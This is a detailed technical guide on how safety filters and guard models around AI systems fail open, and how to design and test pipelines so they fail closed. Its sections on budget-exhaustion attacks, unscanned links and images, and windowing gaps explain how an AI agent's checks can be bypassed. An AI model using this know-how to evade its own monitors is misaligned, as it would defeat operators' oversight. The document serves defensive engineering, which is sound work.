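AISIX runs no filter on its file upload and download routes, whatever the value of `fail_open`, so text that it would block in a chat message goes through in a file. The usage record doesn't show that the check was skipped. A filter that the operator defines but doesn't attach to any model, user or team also checks nothing, although the gateway logs a warning. A filter attached to one model doesn't check requests addressed to a group containing that model, even when the gateway sends them to that model.

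### Libraries inside the application

OpenAI's Guardrails library is a replacement for its ordinary client software that adds safety checks. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes two modes for handling a check that fails to run. In the default mode, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns for harmless text, and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for the opposite policy. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true turns on "Fail-Secure Mode", in which the library raises an error that stops the request unless the application handles it. OpenAI documents the same default for the TypeScript version.

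OpenAI's example of a safety check error is an invalid model name. If a developer misspells the guard model's name, the check fails on every request, so the application runs unprotected from its first day while appearing to work.

The security company Mend documents a library with the same setting and default, but its results contain more information. A failed check returns `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. A program that reads only `enforcement_triggered` treats the text as harmless, while one that also reads `execution_failed` can refuse it.

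Guardrails AI, a different library, has an `on_fail` setting that determines what happens when text fails a check, such as asking the main model for a new answer or returning nothing. Developers set it for each validator (an individual check), so one guard can respond to different problems in different ways. `on_fail` may not cover a validator that crashes, which is a different event from text failing a check.

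NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes a jailbreak check in NeMo Guardrails that measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts the text, because jailbreak prompts often look unusual. The check needs its own working language model. It is unclear what NeMo Guardrails does when that model fails, so operators should test that case.

### Coding agents that ask someone

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs approval for some actions, and a second model can review them in place of the user. The code change that introduced this reviewer, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, made it fail closed, denying the action on a timeout, a failed start, malformed output or any other error. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a common case in which the reviewer finishes but returns no decision, and Codex denies the action.

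OpenAI's Codex reports reviewer timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that an action is unsafe. This is useful because Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The agent can sensibly try the same action again after a timeout, but should look for a safer one after a denial. The user can also approve a denied action for one retry.

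Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If auto mode isn't available to a session, Claude Code starts in manual mode and asks the user before most risky actions. Coding agents can fail closed because a developer can usually take over the decision, whereas a public chatbot can't leave the decision to its user, who may be the attacker.

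The table gives the documented defaults, with the date of the documentation.

| Product | What goes wrong | Default | What changes it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filter down or too slow | Answers unfiltered, with an error in the reply | No setting given | April 2026 |
| Google's model platform with Model Armor | Model Armor unreachable, failing or absent from the region | Answers unscreened | No setting given | October 2026 |
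| The same | Template missing from the region | Request fails | Creating the template there | October 2026 |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor | Model Armor error or unscannable document | Blocks | `fail_on_error: false` | November 2026 |
| AISIX, 0.11.0 or later | Outside filter fails or gateway can't decode the text | Blocks | `fail_open: true`; for most filters on replies, `output_fail_open: true` | November 2026 |
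| AISIX file routes | No filter runs | Passes | Screening before the gateway | November 2026 |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | Check fails to run | Continues as "not triggered" | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | February 2026 |
| Codex automatic review | Timeout, crash or unusable answer | Denies the action | User can approve one retry | April 2026 |

### Four ways code fails open by accident

The code developers write around these products can also fail open, even when the product reports the error correctly. In the simplest case, that code catches the error, logs it and continues processing the request.

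```
try:
    if guard.check(text) == "block":
        refuse and stop
except error:
    log(error)
answer(text)
```

The developer probably added the last lines of the check so that a guard failure wouldn't crash the application. The corrected version refuses requests by default and lets them through only on an explicit "allow".

```
allowed = false
try:
    allowed = (guard.check(text) == "allow")
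except error:
    log(error)
if allowed: answer(text)
else: refuse
```

The second accident happens when a field is missing. Many programming languages let a program supply a fallback value, and "false" is a natural choice for a field called "flagged".

```
if reply.get("flagged", fallback = false): refuse
else: answer(text)
```

If the guard returns an error message instead of a result, the field the program checks is missing and the text passes. Renaming the field would let every request pass for the same reason. Requiring the field to be present and false fixes this, but the OpenAI library's default result would still pass because it is an explicit "false". The program also needs evidence that the check finished, which Mend's `execution_failed` field provides.

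```
if reply.has("flagged") and reply.flagged == false
   and reply.has("execution_failed") and reply.execution_failed == false:
    answer(text)
else: refuse
```

The third accident happens when a guard model gives its verdict as text. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guards, describes a model that writes out its reasoning and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A program that searches only for "VIOLATION" treats any reply without it as safe, including one that the output limit cut off before the verdict.

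```
if last_word(reply) == "VIOLATION": refuse
else: answer(text)
```

Testing for the good word reverses the default.

```
if last_word(reply) == "SAFE": answer(text)
else: refuse
```

The program should compare the whole last word of the reply, because searching the full reply for "SAFE" would also match "UNSAFE" or a sentence such as "this is not SAFE".

The fourth accident comes from running the guard and the main model in parallel to save time, as OpenAI's library does for its "input" stage.

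```
check = start guard.check(text)
draft = main_model(text)
if check is finished and check.result == "block": refuse
else: send(draft)
```

If the guard takes 1.8 seconds and the main model writes a short answer in 0.9, the program sends the answer before the verdict arrives and then discards the verdict. The guard worked correctly, so its log and error count show no problem. The corrected program waits for the verdict before sending the answer.

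```
verdict = wait for check, at most 2 seconds
if verdict == "allow": send(draft)
else: refuse
```

LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes this form, in which the gateway returns no response until the check is complete. The user in the example waits 1.8 seconds instead of 0.9, but running the two steps one after the other would take 2.7. For an agent, the program must also hold tool calls until the verdict arrives, because the main model could otherwise send an email or delete a file before then.

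All four faulty versions work correctly as long as the guard answers promptly and in the expected format. A developer who tests with one harmful and one harmless prompt will see the first refused and the second answered, and will have no reason to suspect a fault.

### One Cloudflare fault with two meanings

The result of a single failure can depend heavily on the surrounding code, as it did with Cloudflare's bot classifier. The classifier gives each request a bot score, which customers can use in rules that block bots. It calculates the score from traits, called features, that are listed in a file. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes.

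On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query that builds this file return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, which exists because the software sets aside memory in advance. Cloudflare's figures don't quite fit together, because it normally used about 60 features and says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120.

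Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one at the time. The new version had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The old version returned no error and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the old version whose rules used the score to block bots turned away many ordinary visitors, while those who didn't use the score were unaffected.

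When Cloudflare's bot scoring failed, its old proxy returned a score of zero, which customers' rules couldn't distinguish from a real score. A low score on Cloudflare's scale means a likely bot, so the old proxy in effect failed closed for customers with blocking rules. Many guard models use the opposite scale, where zero means harmless, so an application would let everything through if such a guard returned zero on failure. A filter should therefore report a failure with a value that can't be a score, and the application has to check for that value before comparing the score with a threshold.

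Cloudflare's login service, Access, showed an error page to people who tried to log in, and none of them reached the application behind it. The company's email security product kept processing mail after losing one source of information about senders' reputations. It detected spam less accurately as a result, but Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

The different symptoms made the fault harder to find. At first, only part of the database had received the permissions change, so the system sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, and the network recovered and failed again. The team initially suspected an attack. At 13:05 UTC, it moved Access and an internal storage service back to an older proxy version because the fault did less damage there. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began, though InfoQ (2026) puts the disruption at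 two hours and ten minutes.

In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had put its December plan for corrupt configuration files into effect. If the classifier can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", and it fails open only if there is no old file. An AI operator could return to the last working version of a guard after a bad update, but this wouldn't help with a prompt that the guard can't read, because an earlier verdict on a different text doesn't show whether this one is safe.

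Cloudflare also banned `.unwrap()`, a shortcut in the Rust programming language, from almost all of its code. The shortcut takes the result of an operation and crashes the program if there isn't one, which is what happened in the new proxy. Without it, programmers have to specify what the program should do when the operation fails. AI reviewers check each code change against the rule, and a person must review any change they flag.

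## How should a guard pipeline treat input it cannot scan?

Requiring an explicit "allow" stops a request when the guard crashes or times out. But a guard that has silently cut a document to fit can still return "allow". The program around the guard therefore has to measure the input's length before the check and confirm afterwards that the guard read all of it. This sketch does both.

```
text = everything the main model will read
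if bytes(text) > size_limit: refuse("too large", size, limit)
n = guard_tokenizer.count(text)
if n > cap: refuse("too long", n, cap)
result = guard.check(text, time_limit, token_limit)
if result.verdict == "block": refuse("against the rules")
if result.verdict == "allow" and result.tokens_read == n:
    main_model(text)
else: refuse("could not be checked", result.reason)
```

### Measuring the input and setting the cap

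The program counts tokens with the guard's own tokenizer because different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. The number of characters is only a rough guide to the number of tokens. Counting takes little compute because it doesn't run the guard's neural network. The size limit applied before this step keeps a 100 MB upload from reaching the tokenizer.

The cap also has to leave room for everything else in the guard's window. If a guard can read 8,000 tokens, and its instructions take up 1,500 and its answer needs 500, the operator should cap the text at 6,000. *Persona Guardrail* describes a production guard with a context cap of 4,096 tokens whose fixed instructions make up most of its input, leaving far less than the full window for the user's text.

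The cap on input length should depend on the guard's accuracy, not on the size of the main model's window, however much customers may want to use it. Chen and colleagues found that most open guards miss far more in long texts well before they reach their limits, so an operator should set the cap at the longest length where the guard still catches an acceptable share of harmful text.

If the program counts only the newest message, a 20,000-token report pasted as four 5,000-token messages stays under a 6,000-token cap, even though the main model reads all four together. Counting the whole conversation fixes this, but long conversations then reach the cap too, and the operator has to drop old messages from both the guard's input and the main model's.

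### Refusing the excess

A good refusal gives the size of the input and the limit. When a document is too big for Model Armor, LiteLLM returns an error containing the text "attachment of 5242880 bytes exceeds Model Armor's 4194304 byte scan limit". The sender can see that removing a fifth of the file would help and that resending it unchanged would not. The status code matters for the same reason. Error 413, "request too large", signals that the request needs to change, whereas error 429 signals that the same request can be retried later.

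Stating the length limit in the error message reveals it to attackers, but this helps them only if longer text gets past the guard, and here the pipeline refuses it. Most vendors publish their limits anyway.

An agent needs a different kind of refusal, because a person may not be watching when it opens an over-long web page. LiteLLM can scan an agent's tool results. If a result is too large for Model Armor to scan fully, LiteLLM by default withholds it and sends the main model a tool failure instead. The agent can then look for a shorter source and continue its task.

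### Passing on the text that the guard read

The guard's verdict applies only to the text it read, so the pipeline should build that text once and give the same copy to the guard and the main model. If the pipeline cuts a document to fit the guard, it has to send the main model the cut version and tell the user what it left out.

Truncating an input before scanning it can reverse a classifier's verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested classifiers on 22 harmful texts whose endings had been altered to make one classifier judge them harmless. The test program limited every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the altered ending from four of them. The targeted classifier scored the 18 uncut texts at about 0.01, close to harmless, and the four shortened ones between 0.75 and 1.00. The paper reports this as a flaw in its own test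 set. In a service that sent the main model the full text, the classifier would have scored those four on a different text from the one the main model read. Here truncation made the texts look more dangerous, but it can also make a text look safer by removing the harmful part.

A pipeline that edits text may also find a match it can't mask. When Model Armor masks sensitive values in text, LiteLLM can pass on the cleaned copy. For documents, Model Armor returns only findings, so LiteLLM blocks a document with a match even if the operator has chosen masking. It does the same when the sensitive value is in a part of a tool result that it can't rewrite.

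### Results that are not "allow"

| Result | What the program knows | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The guard gave no usable verdict | Try once more within the time limit, then refuse |
| Skipped | The guard did not do the check | Find out why; split the text if it was too long, otherwise refuse |
| Partial | The verdict covers some of the text | Check the rest, or refuse |
| Block | The guard read the text and objected | Refuse, and give the rule |

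A program that stores only "allow" or "block" doesn't record why it made the decision, so it can't choose between these remedies. Promptfoo recommends counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones, which also lets an operator notice when skipped checks increase.

"Skipped" can even mean that a filter found something. Model Armor customers can write exclusion rules, which tell a filter to disregard certain matches, but the service applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. According to Google Cloud, if a longer text contains a match that no rule covers in that first part, the filter returns "execution skipped" because the service can't confirm the rules on the full text. A program that treats "skipped" as harmless would let the text through despite the match.

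Some guards report how much of the input they scanned. Model Armor's virus scan returns the number of bytes it scanned, and its sensitive-data filter sets a flag when its list of findings may be incomplete, for instance because the input was too large (Google Cloud). If a guard doesn't report this, the operator's own code has to ensure that nothing was cut, by counting tokens before the scan and turning off truncation in the guard's software.

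A malformed answer also belongs under "error", and it is easy to misread as a verdict. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) took a guard's verdict from the scores it gave to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict should appear. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so the experiments initially used scores from the wrong position and recorded a block rate of zero, although that guard blocks almost everything. The experiments now add up the probabilities of the two labels and record a format failure if the total is far from one. An operator that runs its own guard could apply the same test to every live check with almost no extra computation.

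### Splitting a long document into windows

A low cap on input length is simple and safe but rejects long documents. Windowed scanning splits a long document into pieces and accepts it if every piece passes. Neighbouring windows usually overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one window appears whole in the next.

Let *N* be the length of the text, *K* the window size and *O* the overlap, all in tokens. Each window starts *K* − *O* tokens after the one before, and the number of windows is

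(*N* − *K*) / (*K* − *O*), rounded up, plus 1

A guard that scans 512 tokens at a time, with an overlap of 64, needs 45 windows to cover a text of 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words). Each window starts 448 tokens after the last. The first window leaves 19,488 tokens, and 19,488 / 448 = 43.5, which rounds up to 44 more windows.

Rounding down would give 44 windows and leave the last 224 tokens unread, without raising an error. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) makes this mistake in an example with 1,000 tokens, windows of 200 and a step of 150, where it counts six windows. The sixth ends at token 950, so the text needs a seventh. Missing 50 tokens may do little harm in a search tool, but in a safety filter it leaves a predictable gap at the end of the document where an attacker can put text.

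More windows also mean more false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, the chance that all 45 windows of a harmless document pass is 0.99^45, or 64%, so the guard flags the other 36% of such documents.

The assumed false-positive rate of 1% may be too low. *Prompt Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists a rate of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. At that rate, a 45-window document would have a 76% chance of a false alarm. Ordinary documents contain fewer such words, so the real chance is probably lower. The test may also have been small, since the listed rate matches three false alarms in 95 prompts.

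The estimate is usually too high because it assumes that windows set off alarms independently. Windows from the same document share a subject and a style, so a medical report may set off several alarms while a recipe book sets off none, which concentrates the alarms in fewer documents. If they clustered perfectly, only 1% of documents would be flagged, but every window in those documents would be. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the problem is still real. Their guards flagged 35% of harmless texts cut into 64 segments, which is what independent errors of about 0.7% per segment would produce.

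If errors are independent, an operator who wants to flag only 1% of harmless 45-window documents needs a false-positive rate of about one in 4,500 per window. Raising the guard's threshold that far would make it miss more harmful text. Requiring two flagged windows before refusing would cut the share of harmless documents flagged from 36% to about 7%, but it would also let through a single harmful paragraph, which is enough for an attack.

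Sending flagged windows to a slower and more accurate guard works better. If the second guard wrongly confirms one in ten false alarms, the false alarm rate per window drops to 0.1%, and 4.4% of harmless documents get refused. The second guard reads only 0.45 windows per harmless document on average. It will also clear some windows that the first guard rightly flagged, so the pipeline will miss more than the first guard would alone.

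### What overlap can and cannot restore

With an overlap of *O* tokens, any passage of up to *O* + 1 tokens fits entirely within at least one window, wherever it starts. The table shows the downsides of guaranteeing this for longer passages in the same 20,000-token text, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate per window.

| Overlap | Windows | Longest passage sure to fall whole into a window | Tokens the guard reads | Harmless documents flagged |
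|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 token | 20,000 | 33% |
| 64 | 45 | 65 tokens | 22,816 | 36% |
| 128 | 52 | 129 tokens | 26,528 | 41% |
| 256 | 78 | 257 tokens | 39,712 | 54% |

An overlap of 64 tokens keeps a passage of up to about 50 words whole in at least one window. A 200-token passage placed at random is cut 30% of the time, compared with 39% with no overlap. The guard may still recognise a cut passage if enough of it falls in one window. But operators shouldn't rely on the figures for random placement, because a sender who knows where the windows begin can choose where the cut falls.

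*Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan* (2026) addresses the same choice in scanning blockchain programs for security flaws. It rejects truncation because the cut could remove a flaw, and non-overlapping chunks because they could split one. It uses windows of 2,048 tokens that overlap by a quarter.

Overlap between windows helps only when related text is close together. If a contract defines a word on page 2 and uses it on page 30, a guard that scans page 30 alone does so without the definition. No practical overlap would put both pages in one window. A harmful instruction can be split across distant pages in the same way.

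A guard with a long context window can read the whole document in a second pass and connect the two pages. But it is more likely to overlook a short harmful passage, so it should supplement the windows, not replace them. In an agent, the operator can also check each action the main model proposes. An action is usually short, so the guard can read all of it, however long the document that prompted it. This check catches an email to a stranger but not a misleading summary.

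### Budgets on time and generated tokens

A length cap limits what the guard reads. The operator also needs to limit how long a check may run and, if the guard writes out its reasoning, how many tokens it may write. These limits need to be set separately for each guard. Na measured a median of about 10 seconds and 238 tokens per verdict for a reasoning guard, and 68 milliseconds for one that returns only a label. A two-second limit would be ample for the label-only guard but would cut off more than half of the reasoning guard's checks.

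If a guard outputs only a label and caps input length, the operator can work out in advance how long the longest check will take. At Meta's published speeds, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes about 4.2 seconds to scan 45 windows one after another, and the smaller version takes about 0.9 seconds. The time limit should cover the whole document, because 45 calls that each stay under a two-second limit can take nearly 90 seconds in total.

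A budget limits how much computing a guard uses, but a guard that runs out before finishing hasn't reached a decision. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) shows how a reasoning model can run out in a system that answers questions from a document collection. The model's reasoning and answer share an allowance of output tokens. A longer or noisier prompt leads to longer reasoning, and if the model uses up the allowance while still reasoning, it returns no answer. On the first attempt, 42 of 234 answers (17.9%) came back empty. Even with an allowance of 4,096 tokens and a retry at 8,192, between 1.8% and 5.4% of answers were missing, depending on the set-up.

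The paper recommends detecting empty answers instead of scoring them as wrong, and considers any token limit under 2,000 unsafe for a reasoning model with long instructions. The system studied wasn't a safety filter, so the rates don't apply to guards, but a guard that reasons before giving its verdict has the same weakness.

Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker deliberately exhausts the guard's time budget. They ran an agent on ten shopping tasks on a website whose pages contained hidden text that made the guard reason at great length, and they limited each check to 30 seconds.

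| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Altered website, action allowed after a timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Altered website, action blocked after a timeout | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the program allowed unchecked actions, the agent entered payment details and placed an order in 11 steps, and the check timed out on ten of them. When the program blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions. Steps then took 57.5 seconds on average, almost twice the limit, so the program apparently retried some checks.

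The agent completed slightly more tasks with the guard out of action than on the ordinary website. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the timeouts, which skipped checks that would have raised false alarms. There were only ten tasks, though, so a difference of one or two could be chance. An operator who judged the settings by completed tasks would choose the one that let an unchecked order through.

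A token limit worked the same way. In a test with several cooperating agents, a guard that ran out of tokens passed malicious content it would normally block. In a desktop agent, the program found no answer in the cut-off reply and treated the action as unsafe. Replacing the guard with a more capable model didn't help, because stronger models followed the hidden text more faithfully and reasoned for longer.

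Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the pipeline blocks or allows input it cannot scan. But the loss is much larger if the pipeline allows it, because the owner of a hostile web page can then get an agent to carry out an action that nobody checked. If the pipeline blocks the input, the owner can stop the agent from finishing a purchase on that page, which the owner could also do by taking the page down.

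When the reasoning guard runs out of budget, an operator can refuse fewer requests by switching to a label-only guard, which returns a verdict within milliseconds. But an attacker who can exhaust the first guard's budget can force this switch, so the operator should accept the label-only guard's "allow" only for actions that the user can undo.

### Content that never reaches the guard

Some input cannot be scanned because the pipeline never receives it. A request may contain a link to a file, or the ID of a file that the user uploaded to the model provider earlier, and the provider fetches the contents after the guard has finished. LiteLLM's Model Armor check blocks such requests by default, but a setting can exempt them.

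Operators are under pressure to use that exemption because Google recommends links for its model platform. But any sender can qualify for the exemption by sending a link instead of a file.

The gateway can instead download the file, have the guard check it, and send the main model the downloaded copy. Sending the link after the check would be less safe, because whoever controls the address could serve one file to the gateway and another to the model provider. Downloading takes time and bandwidth, and the gateway should fetch only from approved addresses, or a sender could point it at the company's internal systems. For files in its own storage, the operator can scan each one at upload, record a fingerprint of its contents, and later allow a file without a new scan only if its fingerprint matches. A sender can't get this exemption just by choosing a file format, because it requires a completed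 scan.

Images need a separate decision. LiteLLM's Model Armor check passes them on unscanned, even in tool results. A strict rule would refuse them as unscannable, but that would not work for an application that describes photographs, which needs a guard that can read images.

Operators can easily underestimate how many requests these rules will refuse. LiteLLM has a trial mode that records what Model Armor would have flagged without blocking anything, but that mode doesn't scan attached documents. A trial with few flags therefore doesn't show how many attachments the rules will refuse, and operators may first learn of those refusals from customers.

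### The case against refusal

Length caps most affect people with good reasons to send long text. Even if only one request in 1,000 exceeds the cap, the refusals may include nearly everything that a service's lawyers and auditors send. Some of those users will split their documents by hand, and others will move to a tool without a filter. Windowed scanning avoids driving these users away, but it causes more false alarms.

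An attacker can also make a blocking filter reject legitimate users' requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao began the research on this in 2024, and the revised version of their paper, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), is the source of the often-repeated figure that a short string made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. The string had to be in each of the victim's requests, which an attacker could arrange by tampering with a prompt template saved on the victim's computer. The highest block rates also required the guard's weights. Without them, the researchers reached 51% to 87% on Llama Guard 3, depending on the string's position, and under 16% on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

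The third Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the first, which suggests that its makers had not worked on this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences. Both weakened the attack but left the guards catching fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

A later attack needs no access to the victim's computer. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imperceptibly altered harmless pictures so that guards would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them. When simulated users wrote their own requests, 78% to 84% of attempts succeeded across four guards that read images. The attacker needs the guard's weights, so the method applies mainly to guards that anyone can download. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the filter off, but they didn't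 test this.

Attacks that make the guard wrongly block requests work equally well on services that fail open, because the guard still returns a verdict. If a service fails closed, an attacker can also deny service by stopping the guard from answering. The hidden text in Zhou and colleagues' experiments did this. In one test, four agents shared a guard, and a single altered document kept it busy for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23% less work.

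### Isolation, clear errors and more capacity

The first defence is to limit the effects of a request to the person who sent it, since an attacker who only gets their own requests refused harms nobody else. If a guard can run 16 checks at once and each user may run at most two, no user can take up more than an eighth of its capacity. In the test with four agents, such a limit would have protected the three that did nothing unusual, though the fourth would still have failed.

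Isolating users from one another doesn't contain a harmful document that many of them open. Zhou and colleagues placed one altered file in a software project, and a coding agent's time on safety checks rose from about 138 seconds per task to more than 59 minutes. The file would slow every later session, whoever started it. The program should record which document was in the input when a check failed. After several failures with the same document, it can set that document aside for a person to review.

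Clear error messages help with the attacks that isolation can't stop. Without them, somebody whose holiday photo is refused as violent content can't tell whether the photo, the question or the account caused the refusal. If the message identifies the photo as the cause, they can remove it and carry on. The message should also distinguish "this breaks our rules" from "we couldn't check this", and the service shouldn't count either one towards suspending an account until a person has reviewed it. Shi and colleagues note that repeated false rejections may lead a service to escalate its enforcement, which would punish the victims. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many refusals to inspect the text their software actually sends.

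Adding guard capacity reduces refusals caused by both length and delay, and for label-only guards it takes little hardware. At Meta's published speeds, one data-centre chip could check about 69 documents of 20,000 tokens a minute with the smaller Prompt Guard 2, or about 14 with the larger version. A service that receives 1,000 such documents an hour, evenly spread, would need one chip for the smaller guard or two for the larger.

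Better software also adds capacity. *Persona Guardrail* reports that a redesigned serving system cut the time per check by about 30%. But that guard can reuse its computation on its fixed instructions, so an operator can't assume the same gain for windows full of new text.

Extra capacity doesn't help much against an attacker who can make a single check run for 12 minutes, unless the operator also limits how long each check can run. With a ten-second limit, the attacker needs more than 70 requests to use as much of the guard's time, and a limit on each user's share of the guard can stop most of those checks from running.

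## How can one test whether a safety service fails open?

The code that handles a failed check rarely runs, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years. A team can look for such mistakes by making the guard fail on purpose. The team then sends a harmless message that the guard would normally block and checks whether it reaches the main model.

Engineers can test this by causing faults on purpose, which they call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in a live system. Netflix popularized the idea with the Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in its own live systems (*ReliabilityBench*, 2026). One of them, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random to check that the system would start new ones. The practice became known as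 chaos engineering, which Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, describe as injecting faults into a system spread over many machines to find its weaknesses before they cause failures in production.

Testing the live system avoids the need to build a realistic copy, but it is a bad way to start testing a safety filter. If the filter fails open, customers' real requests go unchecked while the test runs.

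### A procedure for one's own service

1. Set up a copy of the service that no customer uses. Replace the main model with a recorder, a small program that stores whatever text it receives and returns a fixed answer.
2. Choose a marker, a harmless string that never occurs in real text, and configure the guard to block it.
3. Put a stand-in between the application and the guard by changing the guard's address in the application's settings. For now, the stand-in forwards every call and returns the guard's real reply.
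4. Send the marker, then an ordinary sentence. Only the ordinary sentence should reach the recorder.
5. Switch on one fault in the stand-in and send both again. Neither should reach the recorder.
6. Switch the fault off and repeat step 4, to confirm that the service recovers.

Step 4 catches a filter that was never connected properly, even when no fault is present. Weng and colleagues found an extreme case in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser. Its policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision. The engine's log would have shown every forbidden click as blocked, so the test has to check what gets past the filter.

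The ordinary sentence in step 5 helps show whether the failure handling stopped the marker. If the service stops the marker but passes the sentence while the fault is on, something else stopped the marker, perhaps a second filter. The service is then still failing open for everything that filter misses.

The team also has to confirm that the injected fault took effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which injected faults into the cloud software OpenStack, found that 4 of 43 faults from one tool and 2 of 79 from another never took effect during the run. With a guard, automatic retries are a likely cause of such misses. If the stand-in fails only the first call and the application's software library retries, the second call succeeds and the failure-handling code never runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that can make a fault permanent,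 transient or intermittent. A permanent fault is the best starting point here.

```
for fault in faults:
    stand_in.use(fault)
    recorder.clear()
    send(marker)
    if recorder.contains(marker): report(fault, "FAILS OPEN")
    else if stand_in.times_used == 0: report(fault, "NOT TESTED")
    else: report(fault, "stopped")
```

Some services run the guard and the main model in parallel, so the recorder receives the marker even when the guard works. In that case, the team should check whether the recorder's answer reaches the user. For an agent, the recorder can propose a harmless tool call, and the team can check whether the tool runs.

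### Harmless markers

Antivirus makers have used a harmless test file for decades. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) helped develop it so that people could test antivirus programs without a real virus, according to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*. The file is 68 bytes long, and antivirus programs detect it because their makers have agreed to. AMTSO, a standards body for testing such products, has a web page that starts downloading the file. If the download succeeds, the protection is badly configured or falls short of industry practice, according to AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware*.

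AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the file as a way to show that the software is installed and active. Detecting it doesn't show how well the software detects real malware, but that limit is helpful when testing whether anything gets past a scanner that isn't working. A mail administrator could also send the file to a test mailbox in a password-protected archive to see what the gateway does with an attachment it can't open.

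AI guards don't seem to share a standard marker of this kind, so each team has to make its own. If a filter searches for patterns, the team can add the string to its list. Model Armor customers can define a custom format for secrets, which could match the marker. A guard model has no such list, but the stand-in can return "block" whenever the marker appears and forward everything else. This tests how the application handles the guard but not the guard itself, so for step 4 the team should also send a short text that the real guard reliably blocks.

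A marker makes the result easy to read. If it leaks, it harms nobody, and the leak can't be explained by the guard misclassifying a borderline text.

### The test matrix

The table is for a service that should fail closed and that refuses text over a length cap. In the first seven rows, the stand-in causes the fault. In the last three, the guard works normally and the marker is at the end of a long harmless text, whose length the team measures with the guard's own tokenizer.

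| Condition | What the team sets up | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Connection refused | The stand-in accepts no connections | Refusal: "could not be checked" |
| Slow response | The stand-in returns "block" just after the time limit | The same, soon after the limit |
| Error 429 | Every attempt gets "too many requests" | The same, after few retries |
| Server error | Every attempt gets error 500 | The same |
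| Malformed verdict | A success code with an empty reply, a reply cut off before the verdict, or an unknown word | The same |
| Skipped status | A success code, "no match found" and "skipped" | Refusal, or a new check in smaller pieces |
| Partial scan | "Allow", with a count of tokens read that is lower than the number sent | Refusal, or a check of the rest |
| One token below the cap | Marker at the end | The guard blocks the text |
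| Exactly at the cap | Marker at the end | The guard blocks the text |
| One token above the cap | Marker at the end | Refusal: "too long", with the size and the limit |

The marker should not reach the recorder in any row. A service that checks long text in windows should also block the marker in the last row, because the extra token starts a new window. Such a service needs further tests at lengths where the number of windows changes, with the marker at the end, to check whether the program rounds the number of windows down and leaves the last tokens unread.

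The three length rows also need harmless versions without the marker. Text below and at the cap should pass. If it doesn't, the application is probably counting the guard's instructions toward the cap or measuring in characters, and honest users can't submit text as long as they were promised.

A service that passes one row may still fail another. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. In the code that Weng and colleagues print, an exception during the check leads to a refusal, so STORM would probably pass the first row. But the code approves the topic if the model's reply doesn't start with "No", even if the reply is a lowercase "no", so STORM would fail the malformed-verdict row.

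Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, would fail more of these tests. It has an optional check in which a model judges whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The function allows the action if the model's reply is empty, if the program can't interpret the reply, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the function's six exits allow the action. Two later safeguards fail closed when a checker reports an error, but no error reaches them because the function has already turned it into an ordinary "allow". A team that tested those safeguards one at a time would find that they work. The problem shows up only in a test of the whole path, with the fault at the start and the recorder at the end.

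Weng and colleagues analysed the code of 40 agent systems, without simulating outages, and found fail-open handling at 128 places in 30 of them. Most of these places are probably less serious than Gemini CLI's. Of the 146 missing constraints the researchers checked for exploitability, only one lay on a path an attacker could use, and only partly. But their screening considered bad replies from a model, not attackers who overload the checker.

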